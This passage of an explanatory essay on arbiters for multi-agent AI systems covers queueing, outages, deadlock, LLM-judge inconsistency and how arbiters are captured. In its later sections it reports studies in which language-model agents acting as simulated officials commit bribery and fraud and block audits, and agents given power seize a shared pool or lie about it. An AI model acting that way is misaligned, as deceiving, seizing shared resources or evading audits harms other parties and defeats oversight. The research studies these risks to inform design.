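In this model, a single arbiter takes cases in order of arrival, cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and no agent gives up or asks twice. Ruling times vary widely around the average, following an exponential distribution. If every ruling took exactly two seconds, the mean delay at 32 agents would be about 126 seconds, but the queue would still grow without limit at 33. These are long-run averages. At 32 agents, if the queue starts empty, the mean delay would take a day or more to get close to 250 seconds.

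Delay is a poor early warning because it rises by only 12 seconds as the number of agents grows from 20 to 30, then by 235 seconds when two more are added. The share of time the arbiter is busy gives an earlier warning.

The number of agents a system can handle grows more slowly than its arbiter capacity, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Adding a second arbiter to the same queue doubles the capacity but raises the limit only from 32 agents to 45. Halving the conflict rate has the same effect. If the operator can instead split the agents into two groups that share nothing, each with its own arbiter, the system can handle 64.

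Repeated requests can keep an overloaded system from recovering. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an example from October 2025. An AWS system held a lease, a claim that expires unless renewed, on each physical server in a region. A database failure stopped the renewals for over two and a half hours. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to restore that attempts timed out, and each time-out added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system to empty its queues. All the leases were restored about three hours after the database recovered.

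AWS planned to limit new work according to queue length. An arbiter could similarly refuse new cases when its queue is full and tell agents what to do in the meantime. It should also recognise a repeated request as the same case.

### Outages

To limit the harm from an outage, AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends running the coordinating layer in several data centres and saving its records where they survive a restart. Agents should be able to finish work in progress during a short outage. They should send regular signals, called heartbeats, so the system can reassign the tasks of any agent that stops sending them. Agents can likewise monitor the arbiter's heartbeats to detect an outage.

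Extra copies of an arbiter don't help if they all have the same fault. In June 2025, Google Cloud's Service Control system failed. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, it authorised requests to Google's services and enforced policies and quotas. Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that someone added a policy with blank fields, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. The program in each region then read the policy and crashed repeatedly. Google had introduced the faulty code one region at a time, but only a policy change could trigger it, so the gradual release hadn't exposed the problem.

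A drawback of keeping an arbiter's policies outside its code is that a bad rule can spread as quickly as its correction. In its report on the outage, which its customer Ventrata reposted, Google promised to spread such changes gradually and to make the system "fail open", letting requests through when a check fails. Some customers had received no warning of the outage because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

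### Split authority

Running several copies of an arbiter creates another risk, because the network between them can break. Suppose it breaks when a shared budget has $100 left, and one agent on each side of the break asks to spend $80. If both sides approve, the agents spend $160. If each side waits to hear from the other, neither agent gets a ruling until someone repairs the network. Better software can't remove this choice, because the copies on one side can't tell whether those on the other have failed or are only out of reach.

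The usual remedy is to require a majority. With five copies, three must agree on any ruling. Any two groups of three share at least one copy, so if the network splits, at most one side can have a majority. The smaller side has to stop ruling, even if its copies still work. With four copies, an even split would stop both sides, so designers usually choose an odd number.

A copy of the arbiter that freezes and later resumes may still act as if it were in charge. To guard against this, the system can number each period of authority and attach that number to every ruling. The resource, or whatever controls access to it, refuses any ruling with a lower number than the highest it has received. Two copies issuing rulings in the same period are a sign that this protection has failed.

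### Rulings on stale information

The AWS outage began with a check that went out of date. One program regularly produced numbered plans that listed which servers should receive traffic for the DynamoDB database service. Three other programs, called enactors, worked independently to put the plans into effect, so that the failure of one wouldn't stop updates. The failure unfolded as follows:

1. The first enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
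2. The second enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first enactor resumed and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. This removed every address for the service in that region.

After that, no enactor could apply updates, so people had to repair the system by hand. The service was back in less than three hours, but other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon.

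A check at each write, like the one Cursor adopted for its coding agents, would probably have caught the old plan. An arbiter should likewise record how old the information behind each ruling is and recheck that information just before the ruling takes effect.

Later in the same outage, a health checker tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the system repeatedly removed working machines from service and put them back. The extra work slowed the checker and led an automatic safeguard to remove more capacity. Engineers recovered the capacity by turning off the safeguard.

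Frequent reversals of the same ruling are a sign of this fault. To remedy it, AWS limited how much capacity the safeguard could remove. A similar cap on how much an arbiter can change in a given period limits the damage even when nobody has found the cause.

### Deadlock

An arbiter can cause a deadlock by granting resources in separate rulings that each look reasonable alone. For example, it might grant one agent a database and another a processor when each agent needs both. Neither will release what it has, so each waits for the other. The arbiter can also become part of a deadlock, for example if it pauses an agent until it rules but needs evidence from that agent to make the ruling.

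When resources sit idle while agents wait for them, the agents may be deadlocked. A record of who holds and who wants each resource will reveal any circle of agents waiting for one another. An arbiter can prevent deadlocks by making agents request everything they need at once or take resources in a fixed order. If agents must take the database before the processor, no agent can hold the processor while waiting for the database. When prevention isn't practical, the arbiter can undo one agent's work and release what it holds. It should choose an agent that will lose little work, but avoid choosing the same one every time.

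A deadlock can be hard to resolve if the arbiter treats each agent's case separately. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first. That order is hard to arrange if the system handles every car independently.

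### Starvation

An agent starves when others always go ahead of it. In the example with 33 agents, suppose four-fifths of the cases have high priority and the arbiter always takes those first. High-priority cases then get a ruling in about 15 seconds on average, but the low-priority backlog grows by about 100 cases an hour. An operator who watches only the high-priority cases won't notice. Operators should therefore track the longest wait at each priority level.

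When low-priority cases wait too long, one remedy is ageing, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits. Another is to reserve part of the arbiter's time for low-priority cases. Neither adds capacity, so in an overloaded system they only spread the delay more evenly.

Starvation can also occur without a queue. In the radio test by Sultana and colleagues, one app lost every conflict. A limit on consecutive losses would prevent this, but it is suitable only when the ranking doesn't protect something essential, such as safety.

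### Priority inversion on Mars

In a priority inversion, an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one. The best-known case is NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose computer kept resetting after it landed in 1997. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, explains the cause.

The spacecraft had a single processor that always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. A high-priority task distributed data from the instruments every eighth of a second. A low-priority task handled data from the weather instrument. Both sometimes needed the same lock, which only one could hold at a time.

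1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The urgent task needed the lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task couldn't finish and release the lock.
5. At the end of the cycle, another task found that the urgent one hadn't finished, and it reset the computer.

No collected data was lost, but each reset postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

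The remedy was priority inheritance, which gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, release the lock and let the urgent task continue. Jones (1997) traces the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky. The spacecraft's operating system already offered priority inheritance, but the supplier had turned it off by default for this kind of lock because that improved performance.

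An arbiter can block an urgent agent if it ranks requests for processor time without considering which agents hold resources that others need. For example, an urgent repair agent may be waiting for a file held by a low-priority documentation agent. If the arbiter keeps giving the processor to agents ranked between them, the documentation agent can't finish its work and release the file. The warning sign is an urgent agent that misses deadlines while less urgent agents keep working.

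Reeves's team had noticed the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. It appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy, and the team hadn't tested loads as heavy as those on Mars. After the resets, engineers ran the same activities on a laboratory copy with detailed logging on and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. An arbiter's designer can prepare for such faults by testing above the expected load and recording enough to replay a failure.

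### Why no deadline is completely safe

An arbiter that chooses between two options can't be guaranteed to finish within a fixed time. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) proves this for any physical device that makes a discrete choice from a continuous input, assuming its behaviour varies continuously with its starting conditions. The title comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equal bales of hay.

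A donkey starts at position *x* between two bales, one at position 0 and the other at position 1. Its position after *t* seconds is *Aₜ*(*x*).

1. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *Aₜ*(0) = 0 and *Aₜ*(1) = 1.
2. A tiny change in the starting position can cause only a tiny change in the position at time *t*, so *Aₜ*(*x*) has no jumps.
3. A function that goes from 0 to 1 without jumps takes every value in between. Some starting positions therefore leave the donkey between the bales at time *t*.
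4. This holds for every *t*, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

Adding a rule such as "if undecided, go left" doesn't help, because the donkey then has to decide whether it is undecided. Random disturbances don't help either. They make it hard to keep the donkey undecided on purpose, but they can push it into indecision as easily as out of it. Lamport also expected that quantum physics would not solve the problem, although he had no general proof.

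Computer engineers call this the arbiter problem, where an arbiter is a circuit that makes such a choice. For example, a processor regularly checks whether another device has signalled for attention. Suppose 0 volts on a wire means no and 5 volts means yes. If the signal arrives just as the processor checks, the wire may carry 2.5 volts, and some circuits may then read it as no and others as yes.

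The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halves every nanosecond, an extra 30 nanoseconds reduces it by a factor of about a billion. Designers can therefore make this failure much rarer than other faults by allowing a little more time. They can also let the processor wait until the circuit has decided, but then the delay has no upper limit.

For most software arbiters, the risk from the circuits is negligible, and deadlines are a more practical danger. Suppose two agents will follow a default rule if no ruling arrives within two seconds, and the arbiter sends its ruling just before then. The ruling may reach one agent in time and the other too late, so one follows the ruling and the other follows the default. To prevent this, the system can keep a single record that accepts either the ruling or the default, whichever comes first, and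 agents can wait to act until they have read it. They then act consistently, but an agent that can't reach the record has to keep waiting.

Whether an arbiter can safely wait depends on whether it faces a deadline. Lamport compares a driver who has to pass a tree in the middle of the road with one at a railway crossing. The driver facing the tree can stop and take as long as necessary to choose a side, but the driver at the crossing has to decide before the train arrives. An arbiter can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing the resource, for example by giving two agents half an hour each on a processor instead of giving one the whole hour.

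### Inconsistent rulings from language models

A language model may rule differently when it sees the same case again. Researchers have measured this mostly in models that judge which of two answers is better, a task similar to ruling between two agents.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four such judges ten times on identical inputs. All four ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Their verdicts still changed, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall and about 40% on the cases where its verdict changed at least once.

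These changes mostly averaged out when Gemini ranked models across hundreds of questions, so no model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it. An arbiter's errors don't average out this way, because each dispute usually gets one ruling and each error affects a particular agent. An arbiter probably also sees a larger share of close cases, since agents or simple rules can settle the obvious ones.

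An arbiter's verdicts on close cases can be very unstable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of well-matched answers and asked for a verdict on each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair, and in one case 56% did. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the most common verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The test used the default temperature of 1, which adds randomness, so an arbiter at temperature zero should be more consistent.

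An arbiter's verdict can also depend on the order of the options. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the two answers in 1,120 pairs, and the verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also tested larger models, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Among the 16 judges they tested for consistency, a swap changed a median of 9% of verdicts on a common test and 17% on a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder test. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results. Newer models may be more consistent.

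A judge can be consistent and still unfair. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on repeated runs, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split. Repeating a case with the answers in the same order would only make such a judge look more reliable. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge with the answers in both orders and running it at least three times.

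An arbiter can apply the same check to live cases by judging each one in both orders and issuing no ruling when the two results disagree. This doubles the time per case to four seconds, which lowers the limit in the queueing example from 32 agents to 22. With 20 agents and about 680 cases an hour, disagreement rates of 9–17% would leave roughly 60–115 cases an hour without a ruling. That is probably too many for people to review, so low-stakes cases would need a fixed tie-break.

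Majority voting takes more computation. In Yagubyan's test, it took 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. If the arbiter collected 11 votes one after another, each case would take 22 seconds and the system could support only 10 agents. Collecting the votes in parallel would avoid most of the delay but not the extra computation. Voting also can't correct a bias that every vote shares, which is one reason to consider a panel of different models or an appeal.

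All of these studies changed the order of the options within a case. They didn't test whether an arbiter that hears many cases in a row lets earlier cases affect its later rulings. The operator can remove this risk by leaving earlier cases out of the model's input, but the arbiter then can't use its past rulings as a guide unless the operator supplies them in a fixed form.

### What should happen without a ruling

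Every arbiter needs a default for cases it can't settle in time. The main choices are to keep the current state, roll back to an earlier one, or escalate to a person.

| Default | Works well when | Does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Waiting is safe, as with two competing edits to a draft | Conditions keep changing, or the waiting agent blocks others |
| Roll back | The system has saved a working state and can undo everything since | Money or messages have already gone out, or other agents have built on the newer state |
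| Escalate | Cases are rare and someone can respond in time | Many cases arrive together |

Escalating a conflict to a person is never a complete default, because the agents still have to do something while the person decides. In most systems they wait, and this combination of escalating and waiting failed in the San Francisco power cut.

The San Francisco power outage affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power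 outage* that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

Asking for confirmation was a cautious choice for one car at one junction, but it became harmful when the power cut led many cars to ask at once. This also broke the queueing model's assumption that cases arrive independently. A car that holds in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it, while one that pulls over can hold and leave the road clear. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and later updated the software so that cars would cross such junctions "more decisively".

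A designer should therefore choose a default for each kind of action and consider what would happen if every agent used it at the same time. Failing open may suit a request to read public data, but it would be dangerous for payments, because agents could overspend until the arbiter recovered. One compromise is to give each agent in advance a small allowance that expires after a set time. If ten agents can each spend $5 without a ruling, they can spend at most $50 during an outage. Operators should also test the defaults, since AWS warns that teams often discover gaps in untested fallbacks only during a real incident.

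### What to log

The thresholds below are starting points, and operators should adjust them to their own systems. The alarms should run on separate infrastructure, so that a failure of the arbiter doesn't silence them too.

| Quantity to log | Raise an alarm when | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the arbiter's time in use | It stays above 80% for ten minutes | Limit new cases and find the agents that conflict most |
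| Age of the oldest waiting case at each priority | It passes the limit for that priority | Move the case up and check for starvation |
| Heartbeats, and which copy issued each ruling | The heartbeat stops, or two copies rule in the same period | Apply the default and leave only the copy with majority support in charge |
| Age of the information behind each ruling | It is older than the time in which the facts could change | Get new information before ruling |
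| Who holds and who wants each resource | Agents are waiting in a circle, or an urgent agent is waiting for a less urgent one | Release one agent's resources, or raise the holder's priority |
| Reversals of earlier rulings | The same setting changes back and forth three times in an hour | Freeze the setting, if that is safe, and call an operator |
| Changed verdicts on a sample of repeated and swapped cases | The rate rises above the level found in testing | Use a fixed rule for close cases and check for a change to the model or its instructions |
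| Cases sent to people and cases they close | More arrive than they close for an hour | Settle low-stakes cases by a fixed rule |
| Number of agents following a default | It rises suddenly | Look for a common cause and switch to the plan for a system-wide failure |

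## How an arbiter is captured or abuses its power

A captured arbiter keeps working, but its decisions consistently benefit someone it wasn't set up to serve, whereas a broken one usually helps nobody for long. Capture can happen in four ways, and each leaves evidence in a different place.

| Route | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The operator favours its own agents or income | A cloud company's arbiter gives the company's own agents first choice of processors | The operator's other businesses, and who keeps the payments |
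| A regulated party wins over the arbiter | The operator's largest customer stops receiving fines | Rulings and penalties, sorted by owner |
| Someone who can edit the rules bends them | An engineer changes one weight, and every later ruling follows it | The history of rule changes |
| The arbiter takes resources for itself | An arbiter reserves more and more processors for its own checks | The arbiter's own consumption |

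A single case can involve several routes to capture or abuse. For example, an operator that competes in its own market can edit the rules to favour its own agents.

### Bids that nobody made

An operator can profit dishonestly from an arbiter without changing who wins. In the four-slot example, VCG gives the research agent two slots and charges it 9, the sum of its competitors' two highest losing bids. Suppose the operator keeps the payments and enters a fake agent that bids 5.99 for each of two slots. Both bids lose, because the research agent's lower bid is 6, so the real agents get the same slots. But the research agent now pays 11.98, and testing and support pay 5.99 each. The operator's revenue rises from 18 to 23.96.

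The Research agent can't tell that anything is wrong, because it sees only its own bids, slots and bill, which would look the same if real competitors had bid 5.99.

The operator can take even more by inventing a different bid for each agent. Testing won its slot with a bid of 8, so it can't rule out a losing bid of 7.99, and Support, which bid 7, can't rule out one of 6.99. The three agents would then pay almost 27 in total for slots worth 30 to them.

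Invented bids also give agents a reason to bid dishonestly. If the fictitious agent always bids just below research's lower winning bid, research can reduce its bill by lowering that bid. A bid of 5.10 still beats testing's bid of 5 and wins the second slot, but research's bill falls to about 10.18. VCG is therefore truthful only if the arbiter uses real bids.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, studied which auctions don't depend on this trust. They call an auction credible if the seller can't gain from any lie that would look like honest conduct to every bidder. Their main result concerns a seller that wants the highest expected revenue from one item, with bidders whose values are independent and come from the same distribution. Such an auction can't be sealed, truthful and credible all at once, but it can have any two of these properties:

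- If bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays its own bid, the auction is credible, because invented bids can't change the bill. But it isn't truthful.
- If the price rises until only one bidder is left, the auction is truthful and credible, but it takes many rounds.
- If bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auction is truthful, but bidders have to trust the seller.

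A rising price helps protect bidders from fake rival bids because the seller doesn't know how much the last bidder would pay. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the seller has set the best minimum price, which is 5, and all but one bidder have dropped out at 6. If the seller stops there, it earns 6. If it pretends that a rival is still bidding until the price reaches 7, there is a one-in-four chance that the real bidder drops out first and the seller earns nothing. Its expected revenue from lying is therefore 7 × ¾ = 5.25, which is less than 6.

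These proofs don't cover agents that want several slots each. The extra rounds may also be impractical for an arbiter that runs many small auctions. *Agentic Service Markets* says that its truthful payments provide "no operator-side credibility", so its results on honest bidding assume an honest operator.

Agents can sometimes catch invented bids by telling each other what they bid. If testing and support told research their losing bids, research would see that neither had bid 5.99. But the operator could attribute the invented bids to a fourth agent, and agents that share their bids can also use them to collude. An operator that gains nothing from the payments has no reason to inflate them, though it may still favour its own agents.

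### Google's advertising exchange

When someone opens a web page, an automated auction often decides which advertisement appears. Buying tools bid for advertisers, an exchange collects the bids, and the publisher's ad server chooses among the offers. Google owns products at all three stages, including the exchange AdX and the ad server DFP. Google therefore helps decide which exchange wins a sale while owning one of those exchanges.

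In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of a US federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display advertising on the open web. Google held 91% of the ad-server market (PPC Land, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, 2026). The court also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its publisher ad server, DFP, and used auction policies that disadvantaged rivals (Montoya, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, 2026). The government failed to prove that Google had also monopolised advertiser ad networks.

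One of those policies, "first look", let AdX buy advertising space before other exchanges could bid. Another, "last look", let AdX bid after seeing the best competing offer. Suppose a rival exchange offers $5 and a buyer on AdX is willing to pay $8. Without last look, the buyer might bid $6.50 to be fairly sure of winning. With it, AdX can win at $5.01, and the publisher receives $1.49 less. An arbiter gives its operator's agents the same advantage if it shows them the other bids before they submit their own.

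The European Commission also found an abuse and fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Google has asked for that decision to be annulled, and Mulholland (2025), a Google vice president, wrote that the company would appeal the US ruling.

Other claims are still allegations. Index Exchange, a rival exchange, sued in November 2025, claiming that a Google programme called Project Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by up to 90% while sending full bids through AdX. The Commission's decision also describes this programme. The advertising company Teads sued in August 2026, claiming that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad placements between 2017 and 2023 if Google's buying tool had used all exchanges the way its competitors do. The liability ruling supports both suits in part, but it doesn't establish these figures.

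On 2 September 2026, Brinkema decided that Google could keep AdX and DFP. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as concluding that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Instead, Google must share AdX's real-time bids with rival ad servers, stop using first look and last look on open-web display advertising, and let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders. Google may not use its AdWords buying tool to steer bids to its own exchange unless an advertiser's instructions require it. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee the changes for six years.

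The court had practical reasons for avoiding a breakup. There was no obvious buyer, appeals could have delayed any relief for years, and a sale might have disrupted small publishers that use DFP for free. The new rules can begin to take effect within a year. Brinkema also thought that AI might disrupt the market.

Montoya argues that the court gave too little weight to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair tactic with another. The main weakness of relying on conduct rules is that an operator banned from using last look still profits when its own exchange wins, so it has a reason to find another advantage. The court also rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, which may discourage publishers from reporting problems.

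The remedies in the US case over Google's ad tech may still change. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reported a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. After the court unsealed its reasons, the US Justice Department left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Constantin (2026) notes in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission has taken the view that only a partial sale would fix the same conduct.

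### How a regulated party wins over its regulator

An arbiter can also serve the agents it is supposed to control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices from the state.

An arbiter for AI agents could grant similar favours. It could give some owners free computing credits, or demand a deposit that new owners can't afford. It could ban agents from making direct agreements that avoid its fees, or set a minimum price that protects established sellers.

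Stigler argued that the winners from such a rule have more reason to act than the losers. Suppose a rule earns one owner $1,000 a month and costs each of 200 other owners $6. The losses total $1,200, so the owners as a group lose $200 a month. But the owner that benefits can spend hundreds of dollars lobbying for the rule and still profit, while no other owner would spend more than $6 to oppose it.

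AI agents might weaken this effect, because they can easily read every proposed rule and warn their owners. But the losers would still have to organise, and each would prefer to leave that work to the others.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled capture as a problem of hidden evidence. A legislature regulates a firm but doesn't know whether the firm's costs are high or low. It employs an agency, which sometimes finds proof that they are low. A low-cost firm earns extra profit if the legislature never sees the proof, so it has a reason to pay the agency to hide it.

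Secret payments are awkward, so the firm has to spend 1 + *λ* for every unit of value the agency receives. If the firm gains *D* when the agency hides the proof, it can offer a bribe worth at most *D*/(1 + *λ*) to the agency. The agency's reward *S* for honest reporting therefore has to be at least as large:

*S* ≥ *D* / (1 + *λ*)

Suppose an agent claims to need two processor slots, and the arbiter finds a log showing that one would be enough. If hiding the log is worth 20 to the agent and *λ*, which measures how difficult secret payments are, is 0.25, the arbiter needs a reward of at least 16 for reporting it. If *λ* is 1, a reward of 10 is enough. If *λ* stays at 0.25 but the agent gains only 10 from hiding the log, the reward can fall to 8.

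Laffont and Tirole concluded that an organisation should respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups can gain from capture. A regulated firm would therefore keep less of any cost savings, which would also give it less reason to cut costs. They also found that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed, because the agency can help such a group simply by staying silent.

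In this model, the agency can hide evidence but can't forge it. An arbiter that could forge evidence could also demand favours from honest agents by threatening to report them. Rewarding it for every damaging report would then encourage false accusations.

### What takes the place of a bribe

Money by itself doesn't change how a program behaves. The condition still applies, but *S* and the bribe have to be things that do, or that matter to the people who run the program.

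The simplest substitute is to pay the operator. An owner that provides a third of the operator's revenue can threaten to leave unless the operator reduces a fine or adjusts a threshold. The arbiter still follows its instructions correctly, but the owner has captured the operator, which writes those instructions.

The score used to train or select the arbiter can also work like a bribe. Suppose an operator prefers versions of an arbiter that cause fewer appeals. Owner A appeals against 80% of the rulings it loses, and owner B appeals against 10%. A ruling for A therefore leads to 0.1 appeals on average, and a ruling for B leads to 0.8. The operator will favour versions that rule for A in close cases, even if nobody intends this.

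The operator could audit rulings and penalise wrong ones. If the arbiter loses 1 point for each appeal, it avoids losing an average of 0.7 points by wrongly favouring A. If the operator audits 5% of cases and every audit finds the error, the penalty must be at least 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 points to deter the arbiter, under the same condition that applies to agents.

An owner can also gain influence by controlling information. In AURA, agents declare the effects of their own changes. If only one company can measure an effect, the arbiter has to rely on that company's figures, even when they favour the company's own agents. Parties may also sway a language-model arbiter through the text of their submissions.

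### Bending the rules

Anyone who can edit an arbiter's rules can influence its rulings without changing the arbiter itself. The AWS pattern keeps policies in a separate configuration store, so a person with access to the store could move one agent up the priority order, and the arbiter would correctly apply the new policy in every later ruling.

A small edit to an arbiter's weights can be enough to favour one agent. In the earlier example of a radio cell with three power levels, medium power wins when the weight on coverage is 0.65. Raising the weight to 0.68 makes high power win, with a score of 0.680 against 0.668. This decides every similar dispute in favour of the coverage agent, though it may look like routine tuning in a list of changes.

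Google's "unified pricing rules" show how an operator can present a rule change as a technical improvement. Google introduced them in 2019 as part of a change to its auctions that it described as a simplification. But the rules also stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different bidders, as PPC Land explains, so a publisher could no longer set a higher minimum for Google's buyers than for others. The 2026 order restores publishers' ability to set different minimums.

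To check an edit to the rules, an auditor can run past cases under the old and new versions and see who gains. Suppose the edit changes 12 rulings out of 200, and 11 of the changes help the same owner. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt that owner, a result this lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. That doesn't prove capture, because a fair correction can also help one owner. But whoever made the edit should be able to explain it without referring to that owner.

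Someone could edit the arbiter's rules just before an important dispute and reverse the edit soon afterwards. An auditor who replays the case won't detect this without knowing which rules applied at the time, so the record of each ruling should include the version of the rules.

### Simulated officials

Even without a corrupt operator, agents may abuse the authority they receive. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which each language-model agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a court or a parliament. They compared three structures, which they stress don't represent real countries:

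- A "communist" structure with 21 institutions, central planning and a concentrated executive.
- A "socialist" structure with 23 institutions, an elected parliament and a mixed economy.
- A "federal" structure with 28 institutions and separate executive, legislative and judicial branches.

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of abuse, including bribery, fraud and blocking audits. A run counted as a failure if at least one segment passed set thresholds for severity and confidence. The table shows the share of runs that failed and, in brackets, the share with severe corruption. Severe corruption covers only eight of the 14 kinds, such as bribery and theft.

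| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (16.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

Claude failed in 10% of runs under the socialist structure (95% confidence interval 0.3–45%), 40% under the communist one (12–74%) and 80% under the federal one (44–97%), with only ten runs for each. The difference between 10% and 80% is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.005 by Fisher's exact test), but the samples are too small to show that 40% differs from either. The other cells contain 8 to 12 runs each.

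Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time. The table only partly supports this. Under the socialist structure, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models, a wider range than any single model showed across the three structures.

The results also don't show which feature of a structure helped. The paper credits distributed authority and collective oversight for the socialist structure's lower rates. But the federal structure also divided authority, and Claude did worst there. The structures differed in their institutions, economies and numbers of agents, any of which could have affected the results.

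Severe corruption also varied unevenly with model size. It peaked in the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and was lower in the 9-billion version under two of the three structures. The paper suggests that enough capability can overwhelm any structure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than any of these models and failed less often than all of them.

Because a single flagged segment fails a whole run, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the table, there were about 156 per run. A judge that wrongly flagged one segment in 200 would then fail about 54% of clean runs. The true rate of false alarms was probably much lower, since nine of Claude's ten runs under the socialist structure passed. But longer transcripts had more chances to fail.

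In a check of 200 segments, human reviewers agreed with 82% of the judge's accusations, and the judge found 74% of the cases the reviewers identified. The paper says that simple safeguards reduce risk in some settings, but it marks every row in its table of safeguard tests "not run", so it gives no evidence on how well a written charter or a ban on private messages would work.

### Permission to seize a shared pool

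An arbiter may also compete for the resource it divides. For example, one that runs on the processors it allocates can give itself more time to check cases and leave less for everyone else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what language-model agents do when one of them has the right to take everything.

Four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent could take up to $30, and whatever remained then doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed. An agent's payoff was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

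The game had four versions. In one, all the agents had equal power. In another, a "boss" moved after seeing what the others had taken, but was still limited to $30. In the other two, a "king" moved last and could take everything that was left. One of these also let the king tell the others how much was in the pool, truthfully or not.

Seizing the pool was usually unprofitable, even for the king. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes all of it, the king earns 25 and the game ends. If the king takes only $15, the king earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, and the pool refills. Taking $15 earns the king 5 less in that round, but it earns 20 in every round for as long as the others also keep taking $15.

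The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, survival was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5's pool always survived when the most powerful agent could take at most $30, and never survived without that limit.

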